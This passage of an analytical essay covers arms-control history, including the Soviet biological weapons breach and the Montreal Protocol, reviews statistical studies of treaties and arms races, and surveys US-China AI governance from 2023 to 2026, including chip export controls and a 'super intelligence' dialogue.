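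Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The American government suspected that the anthrax had come from the plant but could not prove it.

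Outsiders began to understand the size of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Matthew Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues then investigated in Sverdlovsk and reported in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

It is still unclear why Soviet leaders broke a treaty they had just accepted. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested that an FBI deception operation may have misled them into thinking the United States had kept a secret programme. Others point to a powerful military and scientific bureaucracy that wanted to catch up with Western biology. The Russian military archives that might settle the question remain closed.

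The United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile agreements and the biological weapons ban within weeks of each other, when they trusted each other equally little. They mostly kept the missile limits, but the Soviet Union broke the biological ban on a huge scale. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the contents of fermentation tanks, and a government cannot punish a breach it does not know about. The agreements also differed in how much they required. The missile limits left both arsenals largely intact, while the biological ban required the Soviet Union to give up a whole category of weapon.

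Inspection would have been difficult even with more goodwill, because laboratories that study dangerous germs also make vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would put its defence work and its companies' secrets at risk.

### The ozone layer, 1987

The effort to protect the ozone layer was the most successful of the five attempts at restraint. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, the gas that protects people from harmful ultraviolet light. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs at the time. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European governments, which had their own producers to protect, resisted strict limits.

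The governments were mostly friendly but distrusted one another's motives. European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" and suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. The governments nevertheless agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to cut CFCs by half by 1998, a compromise between the American proposal of a 95% cut and the European preference for a freeze.

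For the United States, the cuts were worth making even alone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reproduces these estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States acts alone | All parties act |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to the United States** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Costs to the United States** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net gain** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

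On these figures, acting alone would have remained worthwhile until the costs were 65 times higher. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer and cataracts. The estimates run to 2165 and depend heavily on how one values future lives, but Sunstein argues that what mattered was how officials saw the costs and benefits at the time.

If those figures are even roughly right, restraint was the United States' best choice whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust game. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because other countries would cause a growing share of the damage. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% with the treaty.

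American industry's position changed as well. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) studied DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but CFCs were no longer very profitable, partly because the ban on spray cans had left American producers with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the skill to make them, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs remained available.

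In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the threat of American regulation also influenced the company. According to *Clean Air Warrior*, an account by the environmental group NRDC, that threat grew when NRDC sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production. Without a treaty, American firms might have faced limits that their foreign competitors escaped.

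Poorer countries had less to gain. They used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators, and skin cancer is mainly a danger to people with light skin. Legal Planet's *Climate change ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019) explains that the treaty was needed to keep producers from starting up in such countries. The negotiators allowed developing countries to increase their use for ten years before cutting it. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined.

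Rich countries agreed to pay for much of the change. By the end of 2025 they had pledged $5.14 billion in total, and by June 2026 projects in 144 developing countries had received about $4.5 billion in approved funding, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The payments were generous, but they also protected the paying countries' own citizens.

Reiner Grundmann rejects Sunstein's view that cost-benefit analysis decided American policy. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he credits a coalition of scientists, diplomats and environmental officials that prevailed despite long resistance from the Reagan White House. He also thinks chance mattered. In his view, for example, the German Greens' entry into parliament led the European side to drop its opposition. Sunstein reports sharp disagreement within the administration and says a study by the president's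 economic advisers helped resolve it.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Grundmann's tone suggests. Campaigners can force a government to look at a problem, and low costs then make it easier for that government to agree. Grundmann himself says that American producers wanted their European competitors to face the same rules, and that substitutes soon made the targets easy to beat.

Every country has since ratified the protocol. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world, according to the UN weather agency (WMO) report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much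 of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded, but it is a poor model for a technology race. Nobody expected to achieve global dominance by making the most CFCs, and the firms with the best technology stood to gain from stopping because they could sell the replacement.

### Goodwill, interest and inspection

| Case | Relations between the main parties | Shared principles | What restraint offered them | Means of checking | Result |
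|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships, 1922** | Recent allies, with growing suspicion | Few | Escape from a costly race | Ships were hard to hide | Limits held for over a decade; rivals built cruisers |
| **Atomic energy, 1946** | Recent allies, falling out | Proclaimed by both sides | Little that either leader wanted | Inspection, which the parties could not agree on | No agreement |
| **Tests and missiles, 1963–91** | Enemies until the late 1980s | Few at first | Less danger and expense | Satellites and instruments, later inspectors | Limits mostly held; warheads multiplied before deep cuts |
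| **Biological weapons, 1972** | Enemies | A common ban | Loss of a weapon some thought of little use | None | Huge secret Soviet breach |
| **Ozone layer, 1987** | Mostly friendly | Concern for health and nature | Better health and new markets | Reports and air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |

In these cases, friendlier or more principled powers were not consistently more likely to restrain themselves than hostile ones. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree a year after winning a war together, but later limited nuclear tests and missiles as enemies. Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser numbers in 1927, although they had no serious quarrel.

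Enemies could agree on narrow limits, but deep or lasting ones seem to have required better relations. The missile agreements of 1972 left enormous arsenals in place, and the large cuts came only after Gorbachev had stopped treating the West as an enemy. The battleship limits ended when Japanese politics turned against cooperation, even though ships were as easy to count as before.

Shared danger explains more of the restraint, as long as leaders perceive it. Scientists warned of an arms race in 1945, but neither Truman's officials nor Stalin acted as if it were the worst outcome. The Cuban missile crisis made the danger of nuclear war vivid to Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the ozone hole made the danger of ozone loss vivid to the public. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty feared bankruptcy more than catastrophe.

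Inspection was important when a party had a reason to cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen without it. Governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. But the battleship treaty needed no inspectors, and in 1946 the demand for inspection was one of the obstacles to an agreement on atomic weapons. Satellites helped because they could reveal cheating without either side having to agree to visits.

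In every agreement, the parties also gave up things they did not badly need or could replace. They stopped testing in the air when they could test underground, and they limited defences that hardly worked. Trager's general rule is that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." The INF Treaty is a partial exception, since the missiles it eliminated were modern and effective. A state that expects a decisive advantage from a technology would give up much more by forgoing it than any party gave up in these agreements.

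### What norms added

A norm is a shared belief about how one ought to behave, and the strongest norms are taboos. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that American leaders came to see the use of nuclear weapons as wrong, or at least knew that others would condemn it. T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts more weight on leaders' concern for their country's reputation and the precedent a nuclear strike would set. The public may be less inhibited. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike on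 an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

The nuclear taboo is against using nuclear weapons, and it did not stop states from building tens of thousands of warheads. A similar taboo would therefore help least with a technology that is dangerous to develop. The norm against biological weapons also condemns possessing them.

That norm had some effect even on states that broke it. Trager notes that only one country, Syria, has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. A secret weapon is less useful for frightening an enemy, and a secret programme is harder to recruit for. But secrecy also made the Soviet programme harder to discover and stop. Trager acknowledges that nobody can be sure how many biological weapons states would have built and used without the convention, though he thinks they would have used them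 more.

### Why famous cases can mislead

These five cases are not a random sample of technologies. Historians write much more about treaties and about failures that led to famous arms races than about weapons that governments quietly abandoned. Around 1950, for example, the United States tested bombs designed to scatter radioactive dust, then abandoned them without any treaty. A list that included every such decision might make restraint look more common and agreements less important.

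The list also omits talks that never began. If two rivals distrusted each other so much that neither proposed a limit, they left no proposal like the Baruch Plan for historians to study. Omitting such cases may make goodwill look less important than it is, because every pair of rivals on the list was at least willing to talk.

The cases are not independent either. The United States took part in all five and the Soviet Union in four, so the character of two governments, or of a few leaders, may explain much of the pattern. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic episode as a single observation in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they look for evidence in how officials reached their decisions as well as in the final result.

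Inspected agreements may succeed partly because of which governments accept inspection, since a government that plans to keep an agreement loses less by letting others check. The missile and biological weapons agreements of 1972 come closest to avoiding this selection problem because the same governments negotiated both at the same time, but two treaties are limited evidence.

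## Statistical studies of treaties and arms races

Statistical studies cover many more treaties and rivalries than the five historical cases, but in less detail. Some test whether treaties change what states do. Others test whether arms races lead to war, which matters because a race that only wastes money is much less harmful than one that ends in fighting.

### Which treaties achieve their aims

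*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of research on treaties. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies. They pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

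These studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 10% with a standard error of 5% gives a Z of 2, while an effect of 1% with a standard error of 0.25% gives a Z of 4. Z therefore indicates how confident we can be that a treaty had an effect, but not how large the effect was.

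Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some seemed to do harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

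Both titles overstate the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or lack enough rigorous research to show that they have. An average near zero can also hide successes such as the ozone treaty. More importantly for technology races, the review covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out the agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit their missiles.

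Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement as a planned comparison, so the team had chosen to examine it before seeing the results.

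Transparency in a treaty often means only that governments report on themselves, which may explain why the finding on transparency seems to conflict with the history of arms control, in which satellites made agreements possible. Even good information achieves little unless someone acts on it, as in the models of repeated play.

### Why compliance can mislead

States tend to sign treaties they already meant to keep, so compliance can be high even when a treaty has little effect. Suppose 100 states are considering a ban on a weapon, and 60 of them never wanted the weapon. Those 60 sign, and so do 10 of the 40 that did want it. Five of the 10 give up the weapon because of the treaty, and the other five cheat. The treaty appears very effective, because 65 of its 70 members (93%) comply and all 30 states outside it build the weapon, but it has changed the behaviour of only five states.

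George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would do anyway, and that treaties requiring more would need stronger enforcement.

Political scientists have argued over how much this selection problem matters. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the commitment mainly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. They compared governments that had accepted the rule with similar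 ones that had not, and still found an effect.

Such matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can observe. Two governments with the same income, trade and political system may have different private plans, and those plans may determine both whether they sign a treaty and what they do later.

Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Rivals often discuss arms limits because they are already arming quickly, so a simple comparison might show more arming among states with treaties than among those without. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences if they break them.

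The review of treaties inherits these problems from the studies it combines. For example, it found larger effects when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments consider normal, but governments may also sign just as they are changing policy for other reasons. Treaties with penalties may also do better partly because governments that expect to cheat refuse to join them.

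### Shared organisations and votes

In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that states that belong to the same organisations fight each other less, as would be expected if broad cooperation makes conflict less likely. Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom were more sceptical in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004). They found that organisations differed a good deal, and that those with strong institutions and a responsibility for security were more likely to reduce conflict. Shared membership of a narrow trade body, such as a cotton committee, therefore probably does little to prevent war.

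Gartzke found in *Kant We All Just Get Along?* (1998) that states that vote alike at the United Nations tend to have fewer military disputes. But similar votes may reflect similar interests, which would make conflict less likely with or without the UN. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten showed in 2017 that simple measures of voting agreement also depend on the agenda. If the General Assembly votes more often on an issue that divides two countries, their measured agreement falls even if neither has changed its views.

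*Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines defence cooperation agreements, under which pairs of states hold joint exercises, trade arms or share secrets. These agreements produced more cooperation when the two states had many partners in common. This evidence is more useful for understanding allies than rivals in a technology race, because rivals tend to have fewer partners in common and the agreements promote military activity rather than limit it.

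Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025), in *Peace Rules!*, try to separate the effect of treaties from the goodwill that produces them. Using data from 1850 to 2014, they study worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affected some pairs of countries more than others for reasons outside their control. They find that these surges protected small countries from wars with greater powers. The finding supports the value of common rules, but it concerns unequal pairs, not two great powers competing for a lead. It also depends on the assumption that whatever caused a surge, such as exhaustion after a world war, did not itself make the more affected pairs more peaceful.

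### When inspection is dangerous

Comprehensive limits on arms are very rare. Coe and Dalton (2023) found attempts only among the major powers between the world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. Their rarity is puzzling because both sides could save money by agreeing to keep the same relative strength with fewer weapons. Global military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output.

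Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspectors who can see everything may also learn how to attack. They reject the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In their account, an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage worth exploiting.

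In their model, A monitors B, which could secretly try to build a weapon. In each period an attempt costs B *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is the value that an agreement creates by avoiding arming and conflict, and *G* is what B would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out discounting, which matters little over short periods, B can be induced to comply if:

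[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B expects to gain. A finds out if the attempt succeeds, because B then uses its new strength to demand more. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G*, 0.5 for *k* and 5% for *λ*, A must detect at least 21% of failed attempts. If *G* doubles to 120, the minimum rises to 53%.

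If satellites and spies can detect at least 53% of attempts, B does not have to admit inspectors. Otherwise it does, and their visits may reveal where its defences are weak. Suppose A would rather attack than keep the agreement once inspections detect more than 70% of attempts. Any detection rate between 53% and 70% would then satisfy both sides. If the upper limit were 40%, no level of inspection would work.

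Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond compliance, however tempting the weapon is. The two sides don't need to trust or care about each other. But hostility can matter, because a government is more afraid of what inspectors might learn if it thinks whoever sent them wants to overthrow it.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq feared that weapons inspections would help the United States remove Saddam Hussein. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had ended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The agency that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam, so interviewing its staff about weapons could have revealed how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections, and American officials took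 this as evidence of hidden weapons. Although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman also examine the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Britain resisted letting inspectors see its land and air forces partly because inspection would have revealed stocks so low that France might stop believing Britain's promise to protect it. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators dropped their demand to visit any site at any time. They proposed watching a single Soviet factory with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

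The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending in the past two centuries, but three settings are not a large statistical sample. Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety and relied mostly on documents about what officials believed. Other explanations also fit some of the evidence. For example, Soviet leaders became less worried about inspectors just as Gorbachev was changing their whole attitude to the West.

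Better sensors could ease the problem. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying could also help, if both sides trusted them to keep everything else secret. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks we should first ask why adversaries agree to negotiate. A well-designed inspection doesn't help if one of them expects to win the race.

### Do arms races lead to war?

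*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) covers 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high result as an arms race. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always became wars, while other disputes hardly ever did.

Paul Diehl and others objected to Wallace's measure and his sample. The measure multiplies the two sides' growth rates, so it can be high when one side is arming very fast and the other hardly at all. For example, rates of 20% and 1% give the same product as rates of 5% and 4%. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a war with three powers on each side gives nine pairs, even though it may have begun with a single crisis.

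In a 1983 reanalysis, Diehl counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by about 8% a year or more over the three years before the dispute, and he found no clear link between arms races and escalation. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a positive link every time, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. The table includes one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

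| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's results differ less than their debate suggests. With only 13 arms races in Diehl's data, a gap as large as his would arise by chance about three times in ten even if races had no connection with war. A gap as large as Sample's would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. In her data, disputes that followed an arms race were roughly three times as likely to become wars as other disputes. But about three quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

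These researchers all began with disputes, so they missed any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead identified arms races between long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, which counts against the idea that mutual arming usually keeps the peace.

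### Arming because war seems likely

A link between arms races and wars does not show that races cause wars, because the same dispute can cause both. Two countries that quarrel over a province and expect to fight will probably both buy weapons. Measuring military spending before the war does not solve this problem, because governments arm for wars they see coming, and researchers seldom know what leaders privately expected.

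Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. If it is direct, one side might strike first because of the weapons themselves. If it is indirect, a race might strengthen politicians who favour war. If it is spurious, a treaty limiting weapons could leave the danger of war much as it was, because the quarrel behind both would remain.

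Later studies of rivalry have not settled the question. In 2012 Sample found that mutual build-ups made war more likely whether or not the states were rivals, but Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl had reached a different conclusion in 2011.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, finds little sign that arming provokes conflict. It uses data on 161 countries over 75 years and compares each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide trends and recent fighting. It finds no significant increase in conflict in the short run, even though governments that expect war tend to spend more, which should make military spending look more dangerous than it is. Ten years after a 12% rise in spending, conflict is about 2% less likely than average. Countries in the data were in conflict 26% of the time, so this is a drop of only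 about half a percentage point.

The reduction is mostly in civil conflict. In the country data, military spending has no discernible effect on wars between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also find no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of countries. They find a reduction only when they include indirect conflict, such as helping the other country's enemies, and those data contain just 61 conflicts.

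Their results also do not directly contradict Sample's, because they measure two countries' combined spending, so a build-up by one side counts the same as a race between both. In the long run, a 12% rise in spending is associated with 3.6% less conflict for democracies but 0.84% more for autocracies. Higher spending is also associated with more battle deaths, so arms could make wars slightly rarer but deadlier.

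Better data on military spending may help. Existing estimates have gaps, contradict one another and use different currencies and methods, according to ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*. Miriam Barnum and colleagues published a dataset in 2025 that aims to fix these problems, though it cannot show what a government expected when it bought weapons.

### Races with few precedents

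No dataset contains a technology race that ended in a global catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that such races are safe. Sample's data include 53 disputes that followed arms races, many of them before nuclear weapons existed. Even if all 53 had involved nuclear powers and none had led to catastrophe, the true risk could still have been as high as about 5% per dispute.

These studies also measure the wrong outcome for some technologies. A rushed system could cause a disaster without any country attacking another, and a dataset of wars would not include it. Military budgets are a poor measure of a race in which private companies do most of the spending.

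The evidence for enforcement is more relevant, but penalties work only if they can still harm the violator after the violation, and the winner of a decisive race could ignore them. An agreement on a decisive technology would therefore have to detect violations before they succeeded, which would require the intrusive inspections that rivals are most reluctant to accept.

Coe and Vaynman's argument probably applies best to a new technology, because it relies on incentives rather than on how often past races went wrong. They expect limits to be harder to check when the technology is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products, and give cyber weapons as an example. A data centre is easy to see, but the software running inside it is hidden. Two governments that both want restraint might therefore still fail to agree unless inspectors can confirm what the computers are doing without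 learning enough to copy or sabotage the work.

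## Governments in the AI race, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments are far from an AI agreement under which each could detect the other's cheating in time. Between 2023 and 2026 they signed several statements about AI and talked about its dangers more often, but they never agreed to limit its development. The closest thing to a limit was the controls that the United States imposed on chip exports to China.

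| Official act | Did it limit AI development? | Could anyone check it? | Did it include both rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, November 2023** | No | It set nothing to check | Yes |
| **Network of safety institutes, November 2024** | No | Members tested models together | Only the United States |
| **Paris statement, February 2025** | No | It set nothing to check | Only China |
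| **US action plan, July 2025** | No, it aimed to speed it up | Not applicable | Only the United States |
| **China's proposals, 2023 and 2025** | No | They included no inspections | Only China |
| **New Delhi declaration, February 2026** | No | It set nothing to check | Yes |
| **American chip controls, from 2022** | Yes, but only China's | Partly, through licences and customs | No, one rival imposed them on the other |
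| **US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | No | Either side could stay silent | Yes |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but accepted no obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. This was the only practical step taken at Bletchley, and it did not include China, one of the two main rivals.

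The same was true of the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with eight other countries and the European Union. These government bodies test models and study how to make them safer. In their first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Allies can resolve these discrepancies, but rivals who had based a limit on such a test might accuse each other of cheating.

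At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, participants paid less attention to catastrophic risks. China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government said it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more on national security. China gave up nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence that it acted on principle, nor is the British refusal strong evidence of selfishness.

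In July 2025 the White House published its AI action plan, "Winning the Race". It describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. The plan contains more than 90 measures, including cutting regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, exporting American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly. It also includes research on controlling AI systems and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The administration therefore took some of the dangers seriously but did not treat them as a reason to slow down.

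Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai. The proposal built on Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China called for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. China also opposed "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain. These principles are framed as benefiting all countries, but they also serve China's interests, since a ban on such barriers would end the American chip controls. China did not offer to limit its own development or open its laboratories to inspectors.

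At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 governments and international organisations, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. But the declaration was voluntary and brought governments no closer to limiting AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

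### Chip controls

The most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale to China of chips above certain performance levels, along with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded by selling versions that performed just below the limits in China. The administration tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed another permitted chip, the H20.

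The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, in effect halting sales, but that summer it agreed to license the H20 and a rival chip from AMD in return for 15% of the revenue. In December AMD's chief executive said the company held some licences and was ready to pay, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Nvidia was lobbying to sell its more powerful H200, and lawmakers had just left a measure restricting such sales out of a defence bill. A few days later, Trump approved H200 sales in return for a 25% share.

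In the terms of the models, the administration's decision to sell these chips to China for a share of the revenue implies a smaller winner's advantage than its speeches do. A government would be unlikely to help its rival reach superintelligence if it believed the first country to get there would dominate the world. The administration may have thought these chips were too weak to matter, or that China would make its own if it could not buy them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

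The United States and China have also bargained with their export controls. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in Busan in October 2025 to suspend two sets of controls for a year. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. This was real cooperation between self-interested rivals, and each could tell whether the other kept its promise by whether the goods arrived. But the deal covered access to supplies, and if anything it let both countries develop AI faster, by giving China more chips and the United States more rare earths.

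Customs officers can only partly check chip exports. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which customs checks at China's border cannot detect.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

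The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi said that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese report. The statement ruled out one dangerous use of AI but did not limit AI development.

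Talks resumed under Trump in a different tone. In an interview during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was of the utmost importance that the United States keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss safety rules. Enikos' *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek account of the interview, adds that Bessent did not want to restrict innovation.

On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two had discussed issues relating to AI.

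Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term. According to Reuters, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement and said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

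The American government quickly ruled out anything more ambitious. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Kratsios as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

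Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to his prepared remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Most of his reasons appeal to self-interest, though he also spoke of "the responsibilities of leadership".

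Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the United States to rely less on Chinese goods but said this did not reflect hostility. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, replied that both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from Xinhua, in which Xi called on both countries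 to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but much vaguer. Nobody has defined what counts as a major action, or how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, which gives both sides a reason to shorten human review.

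Checking compliance would be even harder. To find out whether a drone could attack without permission, an inspector would have to examine its software, which could also reveal how to defeat the drone. This is a severe form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare less than a week after the September summit.

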